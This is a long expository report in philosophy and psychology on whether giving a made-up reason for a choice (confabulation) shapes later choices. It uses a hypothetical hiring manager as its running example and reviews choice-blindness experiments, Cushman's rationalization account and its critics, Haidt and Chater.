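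Strijbos and de Bruin's main example is an imaginary shopper in the stockings study, whom they name Josephine in their later paper. She picks the right-hand pair because of its position but says she chose it for its superior knitting pattern. Afterwards she buys only stockings with that pattern and recommends them to her friends. When she learns about the position effect, she says she had never thought about stockings before the survey, but she noticed the pattern then and has remembered it on every shopping trip since.

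The 2015 paper suggests that Josephine has made her statement true since the survey and so has earned authority over it. De Bruin and Strijbos (2019), in *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority*, more carefully distinguish the particular statement she made that day from a general statement such as "I like this knitting pattern". Her later purchases cannot make the particular statement true, but she can come to make the general one with authority. Similarly, nothing the manager does next month can make it true that she picked A for his writing, but "I hire people for their writing" may become true of her.

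Josephine remembers the pattern each time she shops, which makes the example more convincing. Her purchases alone would not show that the stated reason had shaped her, since she might have kept buying what she bought before. But she both looked at the pattern and cited it as her reason, and looking may have been enough. To find out whether giving the reason mattered, we would have to compare her with a shopper who examined the pattern just as closely but did not have to explain her choice.

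Josephine changed her behaviour to fit her statement, which de Bruin and Strijbos call upward self-regulation. People can also regulate themselves downward, by changing what they say to fit what they do. The manager might look back over ten appointments, see that she chose the most charming finalist every time, and say "I seem to hire people I like." She would then be a more reliable authority on herself, but her remark about A's writing would have had no lasting influence on whom she hires. Either kind of regulation is enough for a theory of first-person authority, but the shaping view needs some upward regulation.

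There is little evidence about which kind is more common, and de Bruin and Strijbos point out that the stockings study did not test for either. They expect that a shopper who accepted the truth about the position effect would mention it if she took part again. But they also report a choice-blindness experiment in which 85% of the participants who had missed a swap believed that they would have noticed one in a similar study. Some doubted the researchers when told what had happened. De Bruin and Strijbos think that a video of the swap would have persuaded them. That seems likely, but real managers rarely have such direct evidence of their own motives.

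### Confabulation as a failure to follow through

Most researchers treat confabulation as a mistake about the past, but Strijbos and de Bruin think it can also consist in failing to live up to what one has said about oneself. They arrived at this idea by considering people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by brain damage. These patients give explanations that conflict with their past and that they cannot live up to. They also don't keep journals or ask others to help them remember, because they don't recognize that anything is wrong.

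The manager may have misreported her reason, failed to follow through on it, or both. If she invented the reason but then started hiring for writing, only her report was at fault. She may instead have really picked A for his writing and then never looked at a writing sample again, which would make her report accurate but leave her without follow-through. It seems clearer to use "confabulation" only for a poorly grounded report and to treat the later failure as a separate fault. If the word covered both, whether she was confabulating when she spoke to her colleague would depend partly on what she did the next month.

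Bortolotti disagrees with De Bruin and Strijbos about how much consistency to ask for between what people say and what they do. In the paper that introduced Sylvia and Roberto, she argues that people can know their own attitudes even if what they say does not reliably predict what they will do, because nobody's mental life is that stable. De Bruin and Strijbos accept that we ask for little consistency about stockings. But when someone says that he loves his children equally, or that discrimination is wrong, they think his later conduct matters a great deal to whether we should take his word for it. Hiring is closer to these cases than to choosing stockings, since other people's livelihoods depend on it.

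### Self-know-how

Nobody lives up to everything they say about themselves, so de Bruin and Strijbos do not require perfect consistency. They care more about how a person deals with a mismatch between her words and her conduct, and they think we should be suspicious of someone who can always explain it away. They call the skill of dealing with such mismatches "self-know-how", and contrast it with knowing that one has a particular belief or motive. People learn it as they grow up. It includes being open to other people's views of oneself, taking an interest in one's own inconsistencies and admitting mistakes, while keeping enough confidence not to doubt every answer one gives.

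Suppose the manager hires the likeable poor writer next month and her colleague reminds her of what she said about A. She could reply, "You're right, I think he charmed me. Could you read the samples first next time?" Or she could insist, with no sign of discomfort, that his rambling application was beautifully written. In both cases she has acted against her stated reason, but in the first it still influences her somewhat, because she treats the mismatch as a problem and tries to avoid repeating it.

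The clearest example of missing self-know-how is a 76-year-old patient whom the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described in 1995. A stroke had paralysed her left side. She correctly answered questions about the date and her admission to hospital, but said she could use both hands and that they were equally strong. When Ramachandran asked her to point with her left hand, she did nothing, and when he asked why, she said she didn't want to. De Bruin and Strijbos argue that her inability to deal with the mismatch between her claim and her behaviour damaged her authority more than the false claim did.

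One difficulty for their account is that self-know-how is partly a social skill. A charming manager might admit every lapse gracefully, keep her colleague's trust and still go on hiring charming people. De Bruin and Strijbos allow for something like this. They say that people also judge a speaker's statements about herself by whether they save face and keep her standing as a trustworthy partner, and that statements can succeed in this way without being accurate. So a speaker can regain authority over her reasons in the eyes of others even if those reasons do very little to guide her.

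### Acting to fit one's own story

Self-regulation takes effort that people may not particularly want to make. The philosopher David Velleman suggests a motive that would work without deliberate effort. According to Jefferson, who draws on his work from 2000, Velleman thinks that people want to make sense of themselves and to know what they are about to do. They can easily satisfy both wishes by doing what someone with their self-image would do. Velleman cites research on consistency and self-esteem that he says appears to show that people tend to act on the motives and traits they see themselves as having.

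Suppose the manager now sees herself as someone who hires for writing. When she compares next month's finalists, she already understands why she would choose the dull candidate who writes well, but choosing the other would puzzle her. Her self-image guides her even though it began with a mistake about A, because she is trying to act consistently with how she sees herself.

If she hires the good writer only to remain intelligible to herself, she does not yet care about good writing, and a different self-image would just as easily have led her to a different choice. Velleman's motive could still be how she comes to care about it, for instance by leading her to read samples closely until she can tell good prose from bad and the difference matters to her.

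Summers, another philosopher whom Jefferson discusses, illustrates the pressure with a 2017 example. A man gives money to a beggar out of fear, but tells himself that he gave because it is good to help people in need. Around the corner he passes someone else who looks just as needy. If he cares about being consistent, he now has to give again, decide that this person is not really suffering, or add a condition to his reason, such as having spare cash in his wallet.

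Only the first of these helps the second beggar. The others let the man keep his reason and his money, although he at least has to think about whether the second beggar needs help. The manager can draw distinctions like these too. Summers gives a good reason to expect some pressure towards consistency, but people may respond by drawing finer distinctions instead of changing their choices. The manager would find the pressure easier to resist if she were the only person who had to accept the distinction.

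*Authoring choices and constructing the self*, a Brains Blog post in which Bortolotti sketches an early version of her argument about what confabulation contributes to self-understanding, suggests that people who give a made-up reason for a choice become its authors. They know the choice as their own through what they take to be their best reason for it, without having to infer it from their behaviour. This matters little when the choice is between stockings, but people also confabulate about why they support a political candidate or why they expect their relationship to last.

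According to Bortolotti, someone who gives a reason for such an attitude can connect it with her other attitudes and fit them all into a story about who she is. The story can give her a stable picture of herself even if it is inaccurate, and it also gives her something to revise. Unlike a voter who "just likes" a candidate, one who says she backs him for his honesty has reason to reconsider when he lies, even if she first liked him for his voice.

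According to the same post, however, some psychologists have found that explaining an attitude can make it less stable, since people may change the attitude to fit whatever reason came to mind. Bortolotti thinks the two observations are compatible, because giving a reason can both distort an attitude and give the person some control over it. They still suggest different predictions for the manager. Her remark might lead her to adopt a lasting policy of hiring for writing, or it might make her favor writing only until another plausible explanation comes to mind.

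### When the reason is a bad one

Summers and Bortolotti concentrate on the benefits of invented reasons, and Jefferson accepts that such reasons can have benefits. She even thinks an accurate account of one's motives can be worse than a flattering one. A person who blames cowardice for his failure to confront a bully may be right, but he may also give up trying to be brave. With a kinder explanation, he may keep trying and act better next time.

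But the pressure to be consistent applies equally to bad reasons. In Jefferson's example, someone hurries past a beggar in freezing rain and then sees a friend stop and give him money. To protect her self-image as a caring person, she decides she was right to give nothing because he would only have spent it on drugs. The next time she passes a beggar, she already has a principle against giving. Jefferson concludes that what matters morally is the quality of the principle in the made-up reason, not whether the reason was true of the speaker when she gave it.

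The process can be gradual. Someone may excuse a small lie by saying that everyone lies in such situations, and then find that a slightly larger lie is not so different. Jefferson also cites a consultant who overbills clients by an amount too small to trouble him and gets used to charging for more and more time. In each case the person adjusts the standard to fit the behaviour, and the new standard permits worse behaviour.

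Suppose the manager had instead told her colleague "A will fit in better here". This is as inaccurate about her motives as "A writes better", and people in many firms accept it as a reason for hiring. If she lives up to it, she may spend years hiring people who resemble those already in the office. Both remarks could shape her equally strongly, but the firm would have good reason to want only "A writes better" to do so.

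Jefferson expects the strongest effects, good or bad, when a reason both explains what someone did and justifies it. A reason that only explains creates little pressure to repeat the behaviour. In her example, a man who is worried about his finances refuses to lend a friend money and wrongly puts the refusal down to envy. He has confabulated, but he doesn't think envy is a good reason for refusing, so he has no principle to live up to. An experiment could test this plausible prediction by asking some people what caused their choice and others what made it a good one, but Jefferson does not report one.

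### Cushman on learning from one's own actions

If people do come to believe their made-up reasons, that is puzzling, because believing a false story about oneself seems to spread an error from one decision to the next. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) offers an explanation of why human minds might have evolved to do it anyway.

Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, starts from the fact that instincts, habits and social norms guide behaviour, as reasoning does. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped them, so they often contain useful information. An infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then explains the act by supposing that heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it pulled back. But heights are dangerous, and the belief can guide the child in situations that the instinct does not cover.

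In Cushman's account of rationalization, people act without reasons, work out which beliefs and desires would have made the act reasonable, and then adopt them. He calls this a "useful fiction". He distinguishes it from Bem's self-perception, in which people only try to discover the attitudes behind their behaviour, because rationalization may create attitudes they did not have when they acted.

Norms can work like instincts. Cushman cites women in Fiji who avoid certain seafood while pregnant or nursing because it is taboo. Most of the forbidden species are toxic. A woman who concludes that the seafood is dangerous could also stop giving it to her baby or to sick relatives, whom the taboo does not cover. Habits are harder for him to explain, because the experience that forms a habit should also teach the relevant facts. He answers that people forget the facts or never took them in. Someone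 may remember disliking a restaurant without remembering the meal.

This makes the manager's liking for A look more reasonable. If she has enjoyed working with people who explain things clearly, and now warms to such people without knowing why, her liking carries information about A, and "A writes better" is a fair attempt to put it into words. The reason is also more useful than the feeling, because she can apply it to people she hasn't met, for example by putting a writing test in a job advertisement. But if she warmed to A because they support the same football team, the feeling contains nothing useful, and her explanation is a wrong guess that sounds respectable.

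Cushman expects people not to learn from acts they can easily recognize as mistakes. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake need not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. The manager cannot use this safeguard because she doesn't know what her liking was based on.

### What one choice is evidence for

Cushman argues that sound rationalization would approximate Bayesian inference, which is a rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. If *a* is an act, and *d* and *b* are the desires and beliefs that might lie behind it, the rule is

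P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

The probability that someone has certain desires and beliefs, given what she did, is proportional to how likely a person with them would be to do it, multiplied by how likely she was to have them in the first place. Computer scientists use the same reasoning to let machines infer people's goals from their behaviour. Cushman thinks that people may reach roughly the same results through simpler mental processes, without doing the arithmetic.

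To apply the rule to the manager, suppose that before she chose, the probability that she valued good writing in a candidate was 0.3. If she values writing, she picks the better writer 80% of the time. If she doesn't, she picks him half the time. She picks A, the better writer.

The probability that she values writing and picks the better writer is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The probability that she doesn't value writing but picks him anyway is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. So the chance of her picking him was 0.24 + 0.35 = 0.59. Given that she picked him, the probability that she values writing is 0.24 / 0.59, or about 0.41.

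The chance that she will pick the better writer again in a similar choice is therefore 0.41 × 0.8 + 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.62. Her first choice has raised it by only three percentage points.

When she tells her colleague "I picked him because he writes better," she claims much more than her choice is evidence for. She treats it as certain that she values writing, and if that were so, she would pick the better writer next time with probability 0.80. With these numbers, she would need to pick the better writer about eight times in a row before it was 95% probable that she valued writing.

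Her position may be weaker still, because A was also the more likeable finalist. If managers who don't care about writing choose by charm, they might also pick someone like A 80% of the time. Her choice would then be equally likely whether or not she valued writing, and the probability that she does would stay at 0.3.

A cautious manager would say "perhaps I care about writing", but people seldom hedge their reasons this way. On the shaping view, a stated reason may be effective because it is overstated. If a manager who doesn't hedge takes her own words at face value and acts on them, the chance that she picks the good writer may rise from 0.62 towards 0.80. The increase would come from what she said and believed after her first choice, though that choice would have given it very little support.

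### Replies to Cushman

The journal published Cushman's article with a large set of replies, several of which dispute his evidence. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that rationalization is rare, and they examine two of his examples. In one, researchers tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations, and people came to prefer the one they thought they had chosen. Dahl and Waltzer point out that the average rating rose by only 0.08 on a scale from 1 to 6, and that the participants had originally rated the two places equally. The study also did not record the participants giving any reasons. In the other example, interviews with the Fijian mothers showed that most of them already believed the forbidden foods could harm their babies. This is a serious problem for Cushman's use of the case, although it doesn't show that the belief came before the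 practice.

Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach accept much of Cushman's account of instincts and norms but object to his account of habits. When a habit works properly, they argue, the belief and desire behind it were there all along, so the person doesn't need to invent them. When it misfires, as when someone switches on the light in a room where a baby is asleep, people usually admit the mistake. Their objection works well for the light switch but has less force for the person who has forgotten why she dislikes a restaurant, and the manager is more like her.

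Jason D'Cruz worries that rationalization can start with wishful thinking. A scientist who rejects fair criticism may tell herself that her ideas are too original for her colleagues, because she would rather be a misunderstood genius than a stubborn one. She then makes plans based on a false belief, which may end her career, and she has learned nothing useful from instinct or habit. D'Cruz suggests separating this kind of rationalization from the kind that draws on adaptive instincts, norms and habits, and then asking how the two are related. Cushman concedes that rationalization sometimes does harm and claims only that it is beneficial on average. But as D'Cruz says, that is an empirical question, and nobody has yet compared the benefits and harms across cases.

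The most important reply to the shaping view comes from Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who accept that people stick to their rationalizations but think they do so because other people will hold them to account. They cite evidence that people feel less dissonance, and rationalize less, when nobody else knows what they have done. They also describe a study in which having to justify a decision made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to, as one would expect if both groups were choosing what those around them would approve of. Altay and Mercier add that other animals have instincts and habits too, so if rationalization served to extract information from them, it would be odd that only humans do it. Cushman's article mentions research in which non-human primates came to value an item more after choosing it, but this change in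 preference does not involve giving a reason.

A commentary that Sarnecka co-wrote argues that the main advantage of rationalization is that it makes people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners in cooperation. It also argues that rationalization sometimes leads to more adaptive decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate, whereas Cushman expects rationalization to make beliefs more accurate.

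Cushman thinks his explanation is compatible with those based on persuading others. Altay and Mercier disagree, because they think the two kinds of explanation make different predictions. The manager's next job could show the difference. Suppose she moves to a firm where nobody has heard her praise A's writing and nobody will ask her to explain whom she hires. If she kept to her reason only because others would hold her to it, she should now be free to hire the charming candidate. If she has come to value good writing, she should still prefer the good writer.

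## The view that later consistency does not turn a story into a reason

Even if the manager hires the good writer next month, at a firm where nobody has heard her praise A, a sceptic can deny that her remark has become one of her reasons. The sceptic argues that people often choose their principles to suit their verdicts, and that when they do act consistently, their earlier choices may explain it better than their earlier words. And a manager whose words do influence her may choose worse because of them. These arguments are independent, so answering one does not answer the others.

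### Principles that follow the verdict

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, describes how people react to a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately say it was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They mention emotional damage, although the story rules it out. Many keep their verdict even after their reasons fail, and end up saying "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

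Haidt proposes that moral judgments come from quick intuitions, which appear in consciousness without any awareness of the steps that led to them. Reasoning usually comes afterwards, when someone asks for it, and works like a lawyer building a case. He applies this to a study in which people who thought that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion. The researchers took the belief to be the source of the judgment, but Haidt points out that a gut feeling against abortion could just as easily have produced the belief. He offers his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and allows that people sometimes reason their way past an intuition, mostly when it is weak.

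If the manager decides this way, she will have a new intuition about next month's finalists and look for a reason that fits it. She will cite writing if she prefers the good writer and client contact if she prefers the charming candidate.

In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues tested whether people pick their principles this way. In their first experiment, 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half the students, the man was Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the rest, he was Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected the students to assume that Tyrone was black and Chip was white. The students rated the act and general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to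 let an innocent person die to save more people. The researchers combined these ratings into one score for consequentialism, here meaning the view that saving more lives can justify the killing.

Liberal students scored higher when the victim was Chip, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared among 176 people who read about throwing an injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers asked some of these people whether a victim of another race would have changed their answers, and 92% said no.

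Conservatives did something similar when judging civilian deaths in war. Early in the Iraq War, 144 students read about an attack that unintentionally killed civilians. The more conservative students were more willing to accept the attack when American forces had killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents had killed Americans. In a final experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing either patriotic words such as "flag" and "loyal" or multicultural ones such as "diversity". Those given the patriotic words were more accepting of Iraqi civilian deaths, scoring 4.17 against 3.59 on a seven-point scale, though the overall result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

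These experiments compared different people reading different cases. They are good evidence that people's sympathies influence which principle they endorse, but they don't show anyone stating a principle and then dropping it. The one experiment that could have shown this found that people stayed consistent. Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both trolley stories, one after the other. The students' scores on the two stories correlated at .98, and 24 students gave the same score twice. Liberals who read about Tyrone first were less willing than average to sacrifice either man, and those who read about Chip first were more willing. All 38 students wrote that race should not count.

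So the bias affected the students' first answer, which they then carried over to the next case. The manager does something close to this if her liking for A produces a reason that she goes on to apply to other people. But the experiment doesn't show that the students were consistent because of the principle. Two of the four questions were general statements with the same wording both times, and the combined score mixes the principle with the verdict. A student who remembered approving of the first killing, and so approved of the second, would have looked just as principled. The two stories also differed only in a feature that everyone thought irrelevant, so the students had no respectable excuse for changing their answer, while the manager will have several.

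Some evidence suggests that principles do more than this. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, found that people's judgments of moral dilemmas depended partly on how strongly they agreed with rules against doing harm and partly on whether a dilemma drew attention to the rules or to the consequences. Bartels concluded that moral rules play an important but context-sensitive role. This finding concerns the rules people hold, however, and leaves open whether stating a rule adds anything.

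A defender of the commitment view can instead reply that using a principle selectively presupposes a standard that others can invoke. If the manager cites writing when she hires A and client contact when she hires the next charming candidate, her colleague can compare the two statements. If she had said "I liked him" both times, he would have no inconsistency to point to. This reply supports normative binding but not the shaping view.

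### Choosing by precedent

Sceptics still have to explain why people are often consistent, and the behavioural scientist Nick Chater offers an explanation that needs no stable reasons. In an extract from his 2018 book *The Mind is Flat*, he argues that nobody has ever acted on beliefs or desires stored inside them, and that people's accounts of their own motives are entirely invented. If someone asks him why he took the train to London instead of driving, he can immediately cite carbon emissions, traffic and parking. He can also give reasons for Anna Karenina's actions, although she is fictional and has no motives.

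Chater thinks a mind like this does not behave chaotically, because the brain makes each new thought and action by adapting earlier ones, fitting the present to the past as well as it can. He compares people to judges who decide each new case by reinterpreting earlier ones. In a 2018 Nautilus interview, *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths*, he adds that minds work by precedent rather than consistency, so a person's habits can fit together badly.

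On this account, the manager hires next month's finalist because he resembles someone she hired before. She is only repeating her earlier choice, even if he also happens to write well and she therefore appears to be following her stated reason.

Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) discuss a related idea, self-herding, in *Preference Change through Choice*. People notice what they chose in the past, infer that they must have valued it, and choose it again, even if something trivial decided the first choice. Experiments on pain show that choices can be consistent without a stable value behind them. Given two pains and a sum of money, people reliably pay more to avoid the worse one. But someone might pay 20p to avoid a pain and, a few minutes later, 40p to avoid the same pain, because the other pains or the money available have changed. The holiday study from the debate over Cushman's article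 also fits, since people came to prefer destinations they only thought they had chosen.

The strictest form of the precedent account, unlike the commitment and shaping views, predicts that if the manager still chooses A but gives experience rather than writing as her reason, she will be exactly as likely to hire the good writer next month. Chater's own view doesn't imply this, because he says that a good interpretation links the present with past words and interpretations as well as past actions, so "A writes better" could itself serve as a precedent. The sceptic has to go further than Chater and hold that only past choices count.

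Chater's denial that people have motives also goes further than the sceptic needs. If nobody ever acts on a reason, a manager who compares the writing samples before choosing acts on a reason no more than one who makes hers up afterwards, and the sceptic can no longer contrast a story with a real reason. Readers can like the book without accepting all of it. Blackmore and Troscianko (2019), in *Out with folk psychology, in with what?*, loved its first part, which attacks the idea of hidden mental depths, but were less warm about the second, which describes how the mind improvises.

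*Flat thinking* (2018), a review on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, objects that precedents are useless without principles for deciding when they apply. The objection applies to the hiring case. A was charming and wrote well, and next month one finalist is charming and the other writes well, so both resemble A. Something has to settle which resemblance matters, and the manager's remark might do so. In court, lawyers use judges' reasons for a decision to argue about which later cases it covers.

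The sceptic can answer that people often sense a resemblance without stating any principle, so the charming finalist may just strike the manager as another A. This is possible, but the reason she gave could still play a role. Her earlier choice could make her want someone like A, and her remark could affect which of A's qualities she looks for.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models a person's decisions as pattern completion, in which the brain produces a likely continuation of what came before, much as a language model does. The theory covers both conventions, which people keep up because of the weight of precedent, and explicit norms, which people state as rules. Leibo and colleagues recommend the model because it is useful and do not claim that it describes what people are really like.

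### Separating the choice from the reason

An experiment could test the strict precedent account by varying the first choice and the stated reason independently. Participants would first choose between A, who is charming, and B, who is reserved. Both have good writing samples and solid experience, so a participant could plausibly cite either quality in favour of either man. In the second round, C is charming and experienced but writes badly, while D is reserved and inexperienced but writes well. Participants who follow their earlier choice of A will lean towards C, and those who follow the stated reason "he writes better" will lean towards D.

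This gives four groups. The percentages below are invented, and show how many in each group would hire D under three hypotheses.

| First round | Only the choice matters | Only the reason matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A, cited writing | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Chose A, cited experience | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Chose B, cited writing | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Chose B, cited experience | 60 | 40 | 50 |

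If only the choice matters, people who chose A hire D 40% of the time whichever reason they gave. If both matter, citing writing instead of experience adds 20 points whichever man they chose. The experiment needs all four groups because, in the last column, half of those who chose A and cited writing hire D, and so do half of those who chose B and cited experience. Anyone who compared only these two groups would conclude that neither the choice nor the reason had any effect.

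The researchers would have to assign the reasons at random, because people who cite writing unprompted may have cared about it all along. They could ask half the participants what they liked about the man's writing and the other half what they liked about his experience. But a question about writing draws attention to writing, so they would also need a group who rated the samples without giving a reason. They would have to assign the first choice too, perhaps by secretly swapping it, as in choice-blindness experiments.

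Johansson and colleagues suggest a related comparison. After a swap, some people would explain the choice in words and others would rate it in numbers, to see which affects later preferences more. This varies the form of the response, so it would not show whether citing writing has a different effect from citing experience.

The sceptic predicts no difference between the reasons, but a small experiment can easily find no difference even when one exists. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between 40% and 60%, researchers would need about 95 people for each reason, and about four times as many for a gap between 45% and 55%.

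### When the story makes the choice worse

Suppose the experiment showed that the reason does matter. The sceptic could still argue that being moved by one's own story is a distortion.

Suppose next month's post is half writing and half dealing with clients. The dull finalist scores 8 out of 10 for writing and 4 for dealing with clients, and the likeable one scores 5 and 9. With equal weights, the dull finalist averages 6 and the likeable one 7. But the manager now thinks of herself as someone who hires for writing, and gives it four-fifths of the weight. The dull finalist then gets 7.2 and the likeable one 5.8, so she hires the weaker candidate. Good writing does count in his favour, and her stated reason is now guiding her. But the fact that she stated it last month was not evidence about this post or these applicants, so it gave her no grounds for changing the weights.

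If her liking for A carried useful information, as Cushman thinks it might, she could be justified in giving writing a little more weight, but not as much as she does. According to the shaping view, the remark is powerful partly because it greatly overstates what a single choice shows. The sceptic thinks this overstatement is what is wrong with the remark.

A false reason can also make a bad choice harder to recognize. According to research that Haidt reviews, people often stop looking for evidence once they find one piece that supports their view, because they want a coherent explanation more than an accurate one. He cites an experiment in which students with strong opinions about the death penalty accepted research on their own side uncritically and examined the opposing research much more closely. If A's reports turn out to be muddled, the manager may notice the good paragraphs and feel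 that she was right. But the students were defending opinions they already held, so the experiment doesn't show that an invented reason would have the same effect. The manager might have been just as loyal to A if nobody had asked her about him.

The best reply is that other people can correct a bad reason once they hear it. The manager's colleague can check "A writes better" by reading both candidates' samples, but has no way to check "I liked him." In Haidt's own model, reasoning influences moral judgment mainly when people reason with one another, because an argument can trigger a new intuition in the listener.

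How well this works depends on how people feel about the issue and about each other. Haidt expects two people to converge somewhat if at least one of them starts without a strong feeling. If both start with strong opposing intuitions, arguing may leave them further apart. People also move towards the views of friends and away from those of people they dislike, so a colleague who likes the manager may adopt her reason without checking it.

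Even a successful correction may not change the next choice. The people who condemned the brother and sister gave up one argument after another but did not change their verdict. If the colleague convinces the manager that A writes no better than B did, the manager may withdraw her remark and still be drawn to the finalist who reminds her of A.

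## Whether explaining a choice changes what people do next

So far this report has discussed the manager's second choice using only argument and invented percentages. Psychologists have also run experiments in which people explain something and then choose, judge or perform again. These experiments are relevant to her case only if they separate the effect of making a choice from the effect of giving a reason for it.

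### Defending a choice one never made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. People noticed about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. Those reasons cannot have produced the choice, because the participants had chosen the other face.

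*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) added a second round of choices. Forty people, mainly students, chose one face from each of fifteen pairs. The experimenter asked them to explain their choice for six of the pairs, and in three of those six she had secretly swapped the photographs. Participants then chose again from every pair, this time with no swaps. They picked the same face 93% of the time after an ordinary trial, but only 57% of the time after a swap. The 57% includes swaps that people noticed.

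People might have come to like the rejected face more because they looked at it for longer while explaining themselves. In a second experiment, 20 people went through the same card trick, while another 20 were openly given the rejected face and looked at it for ten seconds. Those who only looked kept to their original choice 78% of the time, while those in the card trick group did so 62% of the time after a swap. This suggests that looking was not the whole cause, although with such small groups the difference only just reached statistical significance.

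Johansson and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study as evidence that participants who didn't report the swap had missed it and weren't playing along out of politeness. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened more than on ordinary trials when they reported a swap, but not when they didn't report one. The same result counts against cognitive dissonance as the explanation, since people who felt no surprise probably felt no discomfort either. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception, the idea that people who believe they chose a face conclude that they must like it.

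Neither experiment isolates the effect of explaining a choice. Everyone who was given a swapped face as their own choice also had to explain it, and the people who only looked neither believed they had chosen it nor explained it. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the change came from people believing they had chosen the face and how much came from explaining why.

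### Arguing for a swapped political answer

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) made the missing comparison in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They recruited students at Lund University in Sweden, 140 of them for the first experiment. Each student used a tablet to mark, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with twelve proposals about health care, education and the environment, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. Each point corresponds to a millimetre on the paper version of the scale that the researchers used later.

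An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of them to the other side of the scale, so a supporter of state schools would see a mark showing opposition. Participants read each proposal aloud and said whether they agreed and how strongly. A random half of the participants stopped there. The experimenter asked the other half why they held that view, and listened without joining in. Participants could change their answers at any time.

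Participants rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

People accepted about half of the swapped answers. In a later study (Strandberg, 2020, *The malleability of political attitudes*), one participant had strongly supported a tax on the rich. When she was shown a mark indicating that she opposed it, she explained that people shouldn't be punished for earning more, since they had often studied a lot to get there. Another participant had agreed that downloading copyrighted material for personal use should be legal. When shown the opposite answer, he noticed that it conflicted with his own habits, because he downloaded things all the time, but he defended it by citing the income that people in entertainment lose.

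The table shows approximately how far, in millimetres, people's ratings had moved towards the false answer. The estimates are from Strandberg and colleagues and combine both experiments.

| | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the swap, only confirmed it | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted the swap and argued for it | 30 | 20 |
| Corrected the swap, confirming only | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected the swap, asked to argue | 4 | 2 |

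People hardly changed the answers that the software had left alone, but when they accepted a swap, they often changed sides. In the first experiment, 73% of accepted swaps led to a rating on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer a few minutes later, and 41% did after a week. In the second experiment, the figures were 67% and 47%.

People who accepted the false answer and gave reasons for it moved about ten millimetres further than people who accepted it and gave none. That was one and a half times as far at first and about twice as far after a week. Both groups believed they had given the answer and had said it aloud to the experimenter, but only one group went on to say why. Of the experiments described here, this is the closest to a test of whether giving a reason has any effect beyond that of the choice it explains.

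### Who accepted the swap

The first two rows of the table include only people who accepted a false answer, which they did after the researchers had assigned them to argue or not. Strandberg reports that people asked for reasons corrected 54.5% of the swaps, against 44.6% for the others. The difference may be chance, but having to find arguments may have led some people to notice that the answer wasn't theirs. If those people had the firmest views, the people left in the arguing group would have been easier to move, and they would have shifted further than the other group even if arguing had no effect on them.

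Of 100 swapped answers in the group that only confirmed them, people accept about 55, and their attitudes on those 55 move by 20 millimetres on average. If asking for reasons changed nobody's attitude but led people to correct ten of the 55, and attitudes on those ten would not have moved at all, the average for the remaining 45 would be 55 × 20 / 45, or about 24 millimetres. This sorting could therefore explain about four of the ten extra millimetres. For it to explain all ten millimetres, the people who corrected their answers would otherwise have had to move away from the false answer, which seems unlikely.

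But the ten-millimetre estimate is uncertain. Strandberg and colleagues give a range of roughly 3 to 16 millimetres for the extra shift, and sorting could account for a shift at the low end.

Comparing the groups across all the swapped answers, including the ones people corrected, avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to the groups. On this measure, people who argued moved about 3 millimetres further in each experiment, but neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Arguing probably added something for those who went along with the swap, but the effect looks much smaller and less certain than it does in the table.

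People had also been less confident in the original answers whose swaps they accepted. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 56 out of 100 for those answers and 70 for the ones they went on to correct. In the second, it was 58 and 77. People who did better on a short test of careful reasoning corrected more swaps, while people who said they were involved in politics did not. These experiments offer little guidance on whether one careless remark about experience would change the mind of a manager who has long believed that writing matters most. They are more informative about a manager without a firm view, like the one in the example.

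### What arguing does, and how far it reaches

In the second experiment, explanations took 93 seconds on average. Among people who accepted a swap, those who spoke for longer did not shift further, although one might expect longer arguments to persuade them more if producing arguments persuades people. Strandberg concludes that committing to the attitude aloud may account for much of the difference between the groups. That doesn't quite fit the design, because the people who gave no reasons also had to say aloud whether they agreed. If commitment made the difference, it must have come from giving a reason, however brief, rather than from stating a position.

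Among people who corrected a swap, those who had spent longer on it shifted slightly towards the false answer. Strandberg and colleagues had noticed informally that some people began to argue for the false answer before changing their minds, and they suggest that even a little confabulation affects later answers. But they did not control how long anyone spoke, and people with mixed feelings might both take longer to decide and be easier to sway.

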